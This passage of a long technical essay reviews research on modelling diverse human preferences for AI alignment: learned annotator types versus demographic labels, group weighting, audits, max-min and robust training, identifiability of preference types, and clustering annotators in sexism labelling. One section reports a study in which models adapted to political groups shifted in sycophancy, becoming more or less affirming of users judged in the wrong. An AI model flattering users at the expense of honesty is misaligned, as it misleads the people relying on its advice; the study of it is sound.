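The question also matters for Freedman's plan to recruit new annotators as values change. If those annotators have spent years using chatbots that adapted to them, the chatbots may have caused some of the changes, and researchers could not tell which ones from the annotators' choices alone.

### The reply that a type is only a predictive device

Developers can reply to these criticisms that a type is only a device for predicting choices, like a term in a regression. The number used to label it is arbitrary, and developers keep it only if it improves predictions for people outside the training data. On this view, they do not reify the type, because they do not claim that type 2s exist as a community.

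The reply works for much research. If a developer fits five types to a dataset to measure how much annotators disagree, and then publishes the figure, being in type 2 doesn't affect any annotator's life. The reply also works if the developer uses the types to check a model that treats everyone alike.

When a system gives people different answers because of their types, the type decides what they receive, whatever the developer believes about it. Chun (2018) makes this point about networks in *Queerying Homophily*, writing that they "repeatedly enact what they claim only to describe". A recommendation system that predicts that two groups have different interests, and shows them different things, separates them whether or not the prediction was right. If developers then train the next model on the resulting choices, the separation becomes part of the evidence for the types.

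Wachter would also reject prediction as a sufficient justification. She complains that companies have little incentive to find out who is in a group or why membership goes with an outcome, as long as the correlation holds. She asks for at least an intuitive link between a criterion and a decision, like the one between school grades and success at university. Some uses of a type pass this test easily, such as predicting that someone who has often chosen short answers will probably want another one. Inferring that person's preferences about safety warnings from their choice of short answers does not pass, although the model may predict both preferences equally well.

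The reply is weakest where inferred preferences stand in for people in a collective decision, as in Freedman's jury of reward models. Each model may be only a set of weights that predicts one person's choices, but its output now counts as a vote. Whoever chooses the annotators decides whom the jury represents, and predicting each juror's choices more accurately would not show that the right people were on it.

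## The case for keeping demographic labels

Nobody can tell whom a jury of reward models represents without knowing who the jurors are. McCall's intercategorical approach rests on the same point, because researchers can't measure inequality between groups without defining the groups, at least crudely.

A developer can use demographic labels in three ways. She can give them to the model as an input, so that its scores depend on them. She can use them to decide how much weight each group's views get when she combines them. Or she can keep them out of the model and use them only in audits, to compare how well it serves different groups.

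### Labels as an input

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses demographic labels to estimate how the people of a country would answer a survey question. Instead of annotators, it uses a language model to simulate people. The model first selects which of education, religion and ethnicity, if any, matter for the question; age and gender are always included. The method then lists every combination of the chosen attributes, such as women over 65 of a particular religion. For each of these groups, the model writes a persona and several differing perspectives on the question, and predicts a spread of answers from each perspective. The method averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

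Wu and colleagues compared the results with survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA, which covers 2,088 questions and 131 countries, and from VITAL, its subset on health and the environment. They measured error as the Jensen-Shannon distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, which is zero when the two are identical. They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The ranges below cover four language models.

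| Version | GlobalOpinionQA | VITAL |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, groups weighted equally | 0.267–0.287 | 0.239–0.328 |
| No demographic groups | 0.302–0.315 | 0.283–0.325 |
| One perspective per group | 0.306–0.396 | 0.275–0.336 |
| All five attributes for every question | 0.278–0.289 | 0.348–0.398 |

Removing the groups increased the error in every case except Mistral-7B on VITAL, where it fell slightly. The version without groups still specified which country to consider, so the comparison measures what other labels add to nationality.

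The other two rows support critics of categories. On GlobalOpinionQA, giving each group a single perspective was worse than using no groups, whichever language model Wu and colleagues used. Labels helped only when the method also allowed for disagreement among people who shared them. On VITAL, using all five attributes for every question was also worse than using no groups, so a developer who picks irrelevant categories may do better with none.

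Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may also be stereotypes. They checked the predictions against real respondents for 79 per cent of the groups. With one of the language models, the average error was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for countries. The method therefore captures some information about the groups, but some of its errors cancel out in the national figure.

Real annotators supply the data for Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*. Their model predicts whether an annotator from racial group a would call a post about group t toxic. A shared network turns the post x into a vector h(x), and the model adds one learned vector for the annotator's group and another for the target group:

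z = h(x) + Wₐeₐ + Wₜeₜ.

The model then passes z through an output layer for the annotator's group and another for the target group, and adds the results. Each training example updates only the shared parameters and the output layers for its two groups. With four annotator groups and four target groups, the model needs eight output layers instead of one for each of the 16 pairs, so predictions for rare pairs can draw on data from common ones.

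On the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, the model had an F1 score of 0.65, averaged so that small groups count as much as large ones. F1 is high only when a model catches most toxic posts and raises few false alarms. A model that received the annotator's group as extra words in the text scored 0.55, and one that received only the target group scored 0.49. The share of toxic posts caught also varied less between groups, with a largest gap of 17 percentage points, compared with 23 and 29 for the other two models. When software predicted which group a post targeted, the model's F1 fell to 0.59 and its largest gap rose to 20 points, but it still outperformed the other two.

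These results show that annotators' race can help predict their judgements of toxicity. They do not show that race works better than a learned type, because Gupta and colleagues did not test a model that infers types from choices. The researchers suggest using latent groups in future work to find intersectional identities that broad labels hide. Their model also needs only each annotator's group, whereas PAL, LoRe and VPL need a record linking each person's choices. Someone worried about privacy might rather disclose her race once than have a company keep a profile of her judgements, though others would prefer the reverse.

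### Labels as weights

Gupta and colleagues' model gives a separate prediction for each annotator group, and the developer chooses how to combine them. If π(a, t) is the weight of group a's view on posts about group t, the combined probability is

P(toxic) = Σₐ π(a, t) × P(toxic | x, a, t),

where the weights for each target group add up to 1. Suppose a post mocks Asian people, and the model predicts that 80 per cent of Asian annotators would call it toxic, 40 per cent of Black and Latinx annotators, and 30 per cent of white annotators. With equal weights the probability is 0.475, and the post stays up. If the Asian annotators' view gets all the weight, the probability is 0.8, and the post comes down.

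Gupta and colleagues used the second rule in their experiments, arguing that the people a post targets are often best placed to judge its harm. They did not compare it with equal weights, so their results don't show that it is better, and they warn that a developer could just as easily give extra weight to a privileged group. But the developer has to state the weights openly and can change them without retraining. A developer using learned types can't make this choice, because knowing that someone belongs to "type 2" doesn't show whether they are among the people a post attacks.

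Weights also depend on how the developer draws the categories. If every group gets equal weight, splitting one religious group into two by ethnicity doubles its influence relative to the other groups. Wu and colleagues found that equal weights gave slightly lower errors than weights based on population, apparently because their predictions were worse for larger groups, but they caution that this does not make equal weighting a general rule of fairness.

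Population weights avoid that problem but require accurate figures for each combination of attributes. Wu and colleagues had only separate percentages for each attribute, so they multiplied them. If 20 per cent of a country's people are over 65 and 10 per cent belong to a minority religion, this method assigns 2 per cent to older members of that religion, even if nearly all its members are young. They also use a language model to discard implausible combinations, and they admit this could remove real minorities before the analysis starts.

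### What else changes when a model learns a group's answers

Even accurate labels can have side effects when used as inputs. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four language models to 13 American groups defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. For the main results, they used DPO on pairs of replies to survey questions, where the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply for a different one. Groups within the same category, such as men and women, had equal amounts of training data.

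Training helped some groups more than others. Before training, the models favoured Democrats' most common answer to new questions 40 per cent of the time and Republicans' 35 per cent. Training raised these figures to 53 and 42 per cent. The figure rose from 39 to 48 per cent for women, but only from 41 to 44 per cent for men. Zhao and colleagues point out that unequal gains are not necessarily unfair, since some groups may start further from the model's answers or disagree more among themselves. Naming the user's group in the prompt, without training, made little difference to these figures.

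Zhao and colleagues also measured sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of honesty. In one test, the models replied to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, models trained on Democrats' answers became more affirming of the poster and those trained on Republicans' answers became less so, with a difference of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The models received no group label during this test, and almost none of the posts hinted at the poster's politics.

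One author had left work for five hours while his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. The model trained on Democrats' answers suggested that the employer might have staffing problems, while the one trained on Republicans' answers defended workplace policies. The training question most similar to this case asked whether people had reduced their working hours for their families, and the two parties' most common answers were opposite. As Zhao and colleagues recognise, the difference in advice may reflect a moral attitude carried over from the survey rather than flattery. Even so, a developer who wanted a model to represent a party's views on public questions would also have changed its advice about people's private lives.

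Only three of the seven measures differed between groups by more than chance, and the changes went in both directions, so the evidence does not support a broader claim that adapting a model to a group makes it more sycophantic. The study also cannot separate the effect of a demographic label from the effect of the answers it selects. Zhao and colleagues suggest training on randomly formed groups as a control. Until someone does this, there is no reason to think that a model trained on the answers of a learned type would avoid the same side effects.

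The way Zhao and colleagues built their training data is a clearer case of reification. If 45 per cent of a group chose one answer and 40 per cent another, training treated the second as wrong for that group. They also dropped people who leaned towards neither party, and combined divorced, separated and widowed people into one group. They acknowledge that a model presented as speaking for a group would express the group's most common view rather than its range of views.

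### Labels kept out of the model

An audit avoids these problems because the label never affects what the model produces. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) audited four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models rated posts for harmful content on the same scales as human annotators. For each annotator, the researchers measured how far the model's probabilities were from the annotator's ratings and summarised these distances by their three quartiles. They calculated the same quartiles for the model, using only posts where no annotator had chosen its rating. They then ranked annotators by how closely their quartiles resembled the model's.

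Only one of the four datasets had enough demographic detail to compare groups. Lai and colleagues took ten of its largest combinations of age, gender and region, and counted how many members of each were among the quarter of annotators closest to the model. If group made no difference, about 25 per cent of each group would be in that quarter. When they built the models' summaries from the other three datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa always had the lowest share, at 21 to 22 per cent, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest, at 28 to 29 per cent. The young African men were also the largest group, with 169 members, so recruiting many annotators from a group does not ensure that a model resembles them.

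This is a good illustration of an intersectional audit but weak evidence of bias. A share of 21.6 per cent means about 36 of the 169 men were in the closest quarter, when 42 were expected. Chance could produce a shortfall of that size in the lowest of ten groups. Each share reported for these men also appears to pool the four models, because all the shares are fractions of 676, which is four times 169. The near-identical results from the four models would then not be the sign of robustness that Lai and colleagues take them for. When the researchers used the same dataset for the models and the annotators, the share ranged from 13 to 27 per cent, and these men came last for only two models.

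Other researchers can check a finding about a demographic group on new annotators because anyone can identify the group. They could not do this for a cluster that exists only in one fitted model.

### How a small group disappears

Audits matter most for groups too small to affect a model's average accuracy. Suppose that 1,000 annotators each make ten comparisons about length and ten about whether advice on paying for university should mention the Pell Grant. Half of the annotators pick the concise answer nine times in ten, and the other half pick it three times in ten. In the Pell Grant comparisons, 970 annotators pick the answer that omits the grant nine times in ten. The other 30 are low-income American students, who pick the answer that mentions it nine times in ten. These students are split on length in the same way as the other annotators.

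A model with two types can separate people by the length they prefer or by their view of the grant. If it separates them by length, it predicts 80 per cent of the choices about length. It also predicts that everyone wants to omit the grant, which is right for 87.6 per cent of the choices about the grant, so its overall accuracy is 83.8 per cent. If it separates the 30 students from everyone else, it predicts 90 per cent of the choices about the grant but only 60 per cent of those about length, or 75 per cent overall. Training will therefore favour the division by length.

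A model that captured both divisions would be right 85 per cent of the time. Absorbing the students into the two larger types lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook, but it lowers accuracy for the students on the grant from 90 per cent to 10 per cent.

Adding more types could solve this if people answered enough questions. But if each person made only one comparison about the grant, 124 people would choose to mention it. Only 27 of them would be students in the group, and the other 97 would have chosen it by chance, so the model would have little basis for telling the two apart. A distributional model would do no better, because the students raise dissent on the grant only from 10 to 12.4 per cent.

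A developer who knew each annotator's income, country and student status would find the problem by calculating accuracy for the combination. Calculating it by income alone would partly hide the problem. If 300 annotators had low incomes, including all 30 students, accuracy on the grant would be 82 per cent for low-income annotators and 90 per cent for the rest. This is the argument for auditing intersections as well as single categories.

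Small groups can disappear from labelled data too. Five attributes with four values each give 1,024 combinations, more than the number of annotators in this example. Gupta and colleagues left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander groups because too few examples paired them as annotators and targets. But readers can see which groups are missing from their study, whereas nobody would notice the 30 students missing from a model with two unnamed types.

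### Protecting the worst-off without labels

Defenders of label-free methods can reply that a developer does not need to identify a disadvantaged group to protect it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that no single reward function can represent sufficiently diverse preferences. They propose learning several reward functions and training the language model π to achieve

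max over π of [min over u of Fᵤ(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)],

where Fᵤ(π) is the average reward of the model's outputs according to group u. The last term limits how far π moves from the original model π₀. The rule comes from egalitarian social choice theory and puts the worst-off group first, however small it is. The groups can come from a mixture model fitted to choices, although Wu and colleagues describe the method as needing curated data for each community.

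The rule protects only groups for which the developer has a reward function. In the example of the 30 students, the two learned types both favour omitting the grant, so a model that maximises the lower of their two rewards would omit it too. The students are worse off than either type, but the calculation doesn't include them.

Even if the students had their own type, choices alone would not determine which group is worst off, because adding a constant to all of a group's Bradley-Terry scores changes no prediction. Suppose omitting the grant scores 0 for both groups, and mentioning it scores −2.2 for the majority and +2.2 for the students. Ignoring the KL term, the worst-off group's expected score is highest if the policy never mentions the grant. Subtracting 2.2 from both of the students' scores leaves their predicted choices unchanged, but the worst-off group's expected score is now highest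 if the policy mentions the grant half the time. Protecting the worst-off group therefore requires a separate judgement about how well off each group is to begin with.

*MPO* (2025), which introduces a later method for mixing preferences after training, describes the max-min rule as prioritizing the worst-performing "reward dimension". A dimension such as harmlessness is not a group of people, so improving the worst-performing one does not guarantee that any particular group will be better served.

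A second approach does without groups. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses distributionally robust training, which concentrates on the examples where a model's errors are greatest. A simple version minimises the average loss on a chosen share of the examples, say the worst 3 per cent. No group that supplies at least 3 per cent of the data can have a higher average loss than this, because the worst 3 per cent are by definition at least as bad as any other 3 per cent. The guarantee includes groups that nobody has thought of.

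The guarantee is less useful when people disagree about the same pair of answers. In the example, 12.4 per cent of choices favour mentioning the grant, and most of these come from ordinary annotators acting against their usual preference. A reward model that receives only the two answers cannot distinguish these choices from the students'. To minimise its worst losses, it must give each answer a probability of 0.5. The students' loss falls, but only because the model no longer favours either answer for anyone. To serve the students well, the model would need information about who they are, either labels or a record of their other choices.

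Later methods need similar information. Adversarially reweighted learning trains a second model to find the examples on which the first does badly, then gives them more weight, but it can protect only groups that the second model can identify from its inputs. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) handles demographic labels that contain errors, so its method still requires developers to collect some.

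A developer still needs demographic labels to check whether any of these methods has helped women or low-income students, and she needs enough people from each group she compares. When accuracy is around 80 per cent, a five-point gap between two groups exceeds two standard errors only with about 500 independent choices from each. If a group makes up 3 per cent of the population and each person makes one choice, a developer who recruits at random would need nearly 17,000 people. She can recruit members of the group directly, but then she has to choose the group before she has any evidence that the model fails it.

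## Whether the types are found in the data or made by the model

Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare the same two answers once, and half choose each answer. This split could arise because everyone chose effectively at random or because two groups of 500 firmly prefer different answers, and adding a million more annotators would not help determine which. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Whether this population is divided is not identifiable from one choice per person.

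Asking everyone the same question twice would show whether they are coin-tossers or belong to two firm camps of equal size. In both populations, two people picked at random disagree half the time, but only coin-tossers change their own answers, which they do half the time. If the first answer is coded as 1 and the second as 0, the covariance of a person's two choices is the share of people who choose the first answer both times, minus the product of the shares who choose it in each round. This is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0 for coin-tossers and 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the two camps.

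A positive covariance shows that people differ persistently, but not that they come in types. In the earlier example, half the annotators picked concise answers nine times in ten and the other half three times in ten, which gives a covariance of 0.09. Any population whose rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 gives the same covariance, even if the rates don't fall into groups.

### What unlinked choices can establish

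Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add the possibility that some annotators would abstain or call a tie if the interface allowed it. For each question they define three quantities. The average preference μ is the share choosing the first answer minus the share choosing the second. The persistent disagreement τ is the covariance above with choices coded as +1 and −1, which makes it four times as large. The third, α, is the share of responses that would not be a choice at all. Anonymous forced choices fix only μ. The other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

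α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

When 700 of 1,000 annotators chose a brief answer over a detailed one, μ was 0.4. Up to 600 of the 1,000 could have had no preference, because the brief answer would still get about 700 votes if 400 annotators firmly wanted it and the rest picked at random. In that case τ is 0.24. If 700 firmly wanted the brief answer and 300 firmly wanted the detailed one, τ is 0.84. If every annotator had a 70% chance of picking the brief answer, τ is 0.

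Asking the same annotators the same questions again identifies τ, and letting them abstain identifies α. The developer needs both to decide how to handle disagreement. If both are low, she can treat it as noise. A high τ is a reason to personalise, and a high α is a reason to ask for more information. In simulations where μ took the same values in all three situations, a rule that used only anonymous choices picked the right response about as often as chance.

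Saravanan and colleagues tested only synthetic data that met their assumptions. They assume that annotators without a preference pick either answer with equal probability. If these annotators tend to pick the longer answer, even μ stops measuring preference. They also assume that a person's two answers are independent given her tastes. If an annotator without a preference remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, her random choice would look like a real preference.

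In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove similar limits for rewards when each type of annotator has its own reward function. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result about average values assumed that people always choose the response they value more. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues show that it also holds for unlinked choices in any model where the probability of a choice changes continuously with the gap in reward.

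They also prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate, from unlinked data, how much the reward gap varies between types. M-estimators choose the parameters that minimise an average loss, as most practical training methods do. A Gaussian reward model does output variances, but comparisons do not uniquely determine them, so their values depend partly on the assumption of a bell curve.

### What links between choices and response times add

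Linking pairs of choices by the same person is enough to improve on this. Shirali and colleagues train a network on such pairs to predict joint choices, and estimate the variance of the reward gap as

V = [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(m)².

Here J₁ is the probability that someone who makes the same comparison twice picks the first response both times, and J₂ is the probability that she picks it the first time and then switches. The average reward gap is m, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Since J₁ + J₂ is the probability of picking the first response, the numerator is the covariance from the coin-toss example. The denominator converts that covariance from probabilities to scores.

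For equal numbers of the concise and detailed types, the covariance is 0.09, m is 0.67 and the slope is 0.224, so the estimated variance V is 1.8, compared with a true variance of 2.3. The estimate is rough because the formula treats the logistic curve as a straight line, but it is accurate enough to improve the model's predictions. A model that gave everyone the average gap would predict that 66 per cent of choices favour the concise answer, when the true share is 60 per cent. Shirali and colleagues add ½σ″(m)V to the prediction, where σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function. The corrected prediction is 60 per cent.

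The linked choices can be about different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. But the formula needs J₁ and J₂ for a repeated comparison, and a network that has seen no repeats must extrapolate. The method also estimates an average and a spread, but not the types that produced them. Shirali and colleagues note that identifying types requires further assumptions.

They also consider the ideal dataset, in which a member of every type judges every comparison. They prove that even with this dataset, if there are more than three types, a loss that trains the language model directly can reliably find the best policy for the average reward only if it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. To use those comparisons, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results. Both approaches require the developer to know the types in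 advance.

Another way to recover the average is to record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, an annotator's evidence fluctuates at random while drifting towards the answer she prefers at a rate v, the difference in value between the two answers. She chooses when the evidence reaches b or −b. The probability that she picks the first answer is σ(2bv), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and her average decision time is (b/v) × tanh(bv).

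Stronger preferences therefore produce faster choices. In the Pell Grant example, with b = 1, the users who lose 1 unit take 0.76 units of time on average and those who gain 10 take 0.10. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a function of its response time and prove that the average of these weighted choices converges to the average difference in value, even when each anonymous person chooses only once. On synthetic data and on people's choices between sooner and later payments, their method matched one that was given b in advance.

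The main assumption is that everyone has the same boundary. If boundaries differ, a cautious annotator would look nearly indifferent. A slow reader would too, since much of the time spent on two long chatbot answers goes on reading them. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but the standard datasets for training language models do not yet include response times. The method also estimates the average preference, not the types. It could show a developer that mentioning the grant is better on balance, but not that the people who benefit are low-income students.

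### Directions learned without annotator identities

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* seems to avoid these limits because its method, P3L (Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning), can personalise without annotator identities in the training data. For each recorded comparison, P3L represents the two options as vectors and subtracts the rejected one from the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. P3L keeps both ends of each direction, so it can represent users with opposite preferences. When a new user answers some questions, P3L gives the most weight to the directions that best predict her answers.

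The results are compatible because P3L does not recover types from the anonymous data. If an annotator had chosen the other option, the difference d would become −d and would contribute the same amount to the variance around zero. Annotators' choices affect the directions only through the average of d, which principal component analysis normally subtracts. That average is zero both for two equal and opposite camps and for annotators who choose at random, so P3L would learn the same directions from either group. The anonymous version also learns its vectors without using anyone's choices. The directions therefore describe mainly how the options differ. They are useful if people's tastes differ in the same ways, but they are not evidence that any annotator holds a particular taste. P3L learns about an individual from the new user's answers, which are linked because she gave all of them.

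In the experiments, simulated users each had a single goal, such as having a kitchen robot open the microwave or move the kettle. With four possible tasks, the anonymous version predicted 72 per cent of new users' choices, compared with 78 per cent for a version trained with users' identities and 55 per cent for a single reward model. A robot trained on the learned rewards completed the user's task in 5 per cent of attempts with the anonymous version and 66 per cent with the version that used identities. The developer also has to choose the number of directions in advance.

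### Several types from one skewed population

Data that link each annotator's choices can suggest types where none exist. Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare a concise and a detailed answer three times, and 400 pick the concise answer every time, 300 pick it twice, 200 once and 100 never. If everyone picked it with probability two-thirds, the expected numbers would be about 296, 444, 222 and 37, so a developer would reject a single type. The observed numbers perfectly fit a model with two types, in which 64 per cent of annotators pick the concise answer with probability 0.845 and 36 per cent pick it with probability 0.355.

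The same numbers fit a population without groups, in which individual rates vary continuously from 0 to 1 and higher rates are steadily more common. In such a population, the two types are the mixture model's approximation of a skewed distribution. The psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran drew attention to this problem in 2003, in work on mixture models of how people change over time.

Longer histories do not solve this problem. With five comparisons per person, two types would no longer fit the continuous population exactly, but three would. In general, K types can reproduce the results of 2K − 1 such comparisons, whatever the true distribution of rates. As the histories got longer, the developer would keep adding types instead of discovering that there were none. The types might still predict choices well, so she could not detect the mistake from their accuracy.

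Developers often fit models with different numbers of types (K) and keep the one that scores best on some measure of fit. Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, instead estimate K together with the model's other parameters. Their Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution over K and updates it from people's rankings and ratings. Such models converge on the true number of types as the data grow, provided that there is one and that the model describes each type correctly, but no finite K is correct for the skewed population.

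Pearce and Erosheva applied the model to a panel of 17 reviewers who assessed 25 grant proposals. They found strong support for two classes, one of 16 reviewers and one of a single reviewer. They suggest that the funder consider whether this reviewer's unusual preferences deserve separate attention. That seems a sensible use of the result, though a single reviewer is hardly enough to count as a type.

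They also analysed the preferences of 5,000 Japanese adults for ten kinds of sushi and found eight classes, some better defined than others. If two kinds of sushi differed by 0.1 on the model's quality scale from 0 to 1, members of the second-largest class would rank the better one higher 82 per cent of the time. Members of the smallest class, whose favourites were egg, shrimp and cucumber roll, would do so 57 per cent of the time. This class may partly consist of people who fit none of the others.

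In both analyses, the estimated number of classes, K, equalled its prior mean, which was two for the grant panel and eight for the sushi data. This may be a coincidence, especially with 5,000 respondents. But Pearce and Erosheva chose the sushi prior partly to make the results easier to interpret, and ease of interpretation is not evidence of how many types of sushi eater there are. A developer should at least check whether a different prior changes the estimate before treating eight as a discovery.

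### Clustering annotators by how they label sexism

In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) present MAP-PO, a method that forms types from people's labelling habits and then trains a language model to represent each one. They use EXIST 2024, a collection of tweets that annotators labelled as sexist or not. It has 3,260 tweets in English, with 348 annotators, and 3,660 in Spanish, with 390.

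They described each annotator by three numbers: how often she labelled a tweet as sexist, how often she agreed with the majority of the six people who labelled each tweet, and the entropy of her labels, which is highest when she gives both labels equally often. Entropy depends entirely on the first number, so there are only two independent measures. Entropy is also the same for someone who labels 20 per cent of tweets as sexist as for someone who labels 80 per cent.

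Mohammadi and colleagues grouped the annotators with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each person to the nearest of k cluster centres. They compared values of k by the silhouette score, which is high when people are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. For English, three clusters had the highest score, and their members labelled on average 21.5, 43.8 and 63.5 per cent of tweets as sexist.

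Mohammadi and colleagues kept three clusters for Spanish, although two scored higher (0.465 against 0.349). With two, one cluster contained annotators who labelled anywhere from 7 to 89 per cent of tweets as sexist, and a single model could hardly represent them all. Using three also matched the English design. These are reasonable grounds for training three models, but they are not evidence that Spanish-language annotators fall into three types.

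The choice of measures also affected the clusters. When the researchers left out the rate of "sexist" labels, two clusters scored best in both languages. When they kept three, the new clusters barely resembled the old ones in Spanish (adjusted Rand index 0.14) but matched them more closely in English (0.71). This index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match only by chance.

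#### How training exaggerated the clusters

Mohammadi and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a language model, which they call an agent, for each cluster and combined the agents' labels by majority vote. In the supervised stage, each agent learned mostly from its own cluster's labels, plus some examples on which the clusters agreed or which carried the majority label of all six annotators. They then applied DPO to tweets on which the clusters disagreed, training each agent to prefer its own cluster's label to the opposite one. The table shows results for English with GPT-4.1 mini. Accuracy is how often the agents' majority vote matched the annotators' majority.

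| | "Sexist" labels, lowest cluster (%) | "Sexist" labels, highest cluster (%) | Tweets on which agents disagreed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 21.5 | 63.5 | – | – |
| Supervised, own cluster's labels only | 12.9 | 71.6 | 59.4 | 88.9 |
| Supervised, with shared examples | 21.4 | 64.6 | 45.0 | 89.6 |
| DPO on contested tweets | 1.5 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 86.6 |
| DPO with shared examples | 22.8 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 89.3 |

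The supervised agents with shared examples labelled tweets as sexist about as often as the annotators they represented. After DPO on contested tweets, one agent labelled almost no tweets as sexist and another labelled almost all of them as sexist. The training had turned differences of degree into two extremes that no English annotator held, since individual rates ranged from 10.5 to 93.0 per cent. This is the reverse of posterior collapse, in which a model treats everyone alike.

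The pattern recurred in Spanish and with a second language model, Qwen3-8B, where DPO pushed the two agents to 0 and at least 99.7 per cent. Overall accuracy can hide the problem. In Spanish with GPT-4.1 mini, the DPO agents' majority vote scored better than the other methods' votes because the two extreme agents cancelled out and the middle one decided.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that agents need a shared training signal to stay close to their clusters, and adding pairs on which all clusters agreed did largely correct the overshoot. But another of their experiments suggests that the overshoot may instead come from showing each agent only the cases on which its cluster differs from the others. They sampled eight labels per tweet from each agent, kept the ones that earned enough reward and retrained the agent on them. The agents disagreed on 42.7 per cent of tweets when the reward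 depended only on matching their own cluster, and on 43.6 per cent with the best-performing shared reward. Agents trained this way did not polarise even without a shared reward, perhaps because they also learned from uncontested tweets.

The labels used to represent a cluster can also come from very few people. Of the 228 English test tweets with at least one annotator from the lowest cluster, 171 had exactly one, so the cluster's majority label on those tweets was that one annotator's label.

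#### Whether the annotators' rates are comparable

Each group of six annotators labelled about 57 tweets that no other group saw. An annotator who labelled half her tweets as sexist may be strict, or she may have received more sexist tweets. If the organisers allocated tweets at random, the rate for an annotator with a long-run average of 42 per cent would vary between sets of 57 with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The means and spreads of the English clusters imply a standard deviation of about 16 points across all annotators. Chance differences in the tweets therefore cannot account for most of the variation between annotators, but they could easily put someone near a boundary in the wrong cluster. The error would be larger if the allocation was not random.

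Comparing each annotator with the other five in her group would remove the effect of the tweets. For example, someone who labels 50 per cent as sexist when her colleagues average 60 per cent is relatively lenient, and someone who labels 40 per cent when hers average 25 per cent is relatively strict, although the raw rates put them in the opposite order. But the average of five colleagues would vary by about 6.5 points depending on who was in the group, so the correction would replace one error with another of roughly the same size. An annotator's rate of agreement with the majority also depends on her group, since a strict annotator in a strict group agrees with most people.

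Mohammadi and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They did not cluster annotators by the content of the tweets they had labelled, because groups saw different tweets and the clusters would have reproduced the groups. The same objection applies, though less severely, to the rate of "sexist" labels. A set of tweets labelled by all 348 annotators would have allowed a direct comparison.

### Unstable answers

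Inferring a type from someone's past choices makes sense only if they would make similar choices again. In PRISM, some participants rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 44 of these cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

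The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, where the person had no real preference. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For instance, someone who gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

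Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for inconsistency, so the figures do not show how often PRISM participants contradict themselves. They also used content to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences, so it is unsurprising that they classed all the inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges as non-attitudes. The wider pool they drew on contained 683 pairs of very similar items in which the same participant had rated both items. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20 per cent), which gives a rough idea of frequency, although some of those items may have deserved different scores.

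Someone with a non-attitude answers at random, which repeated questions would reveal. A constructed preference is harder to detect if all of someone's choices come from one sitting. A participant who wants balance that afternoon may favour neutral answers throughout and prefer blunt ones a week later. Her choices that afternoon would be consistent with one another, so a latent-variable model would represent her mood as her type. Repeating some questions on another day would distinguish mood from type.

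Removing inconsistent annotators also has risks. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the researchers excluded the less consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The less consistent half had rated prompts about 13 points lower on average.

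Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. Part of the relationship could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a filter meant to remove noise would also remove many of the more permissive annotators, and a model fitted afterwards could miss a type that was in the data.

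### Responses that are too alike

Even people with firm, stable preferences cannot express them if the responses they choose between do not differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model offers only secular replies, annotators from both groups will choose based on other features, such as length, and any types a preference model infers will reflect those features.

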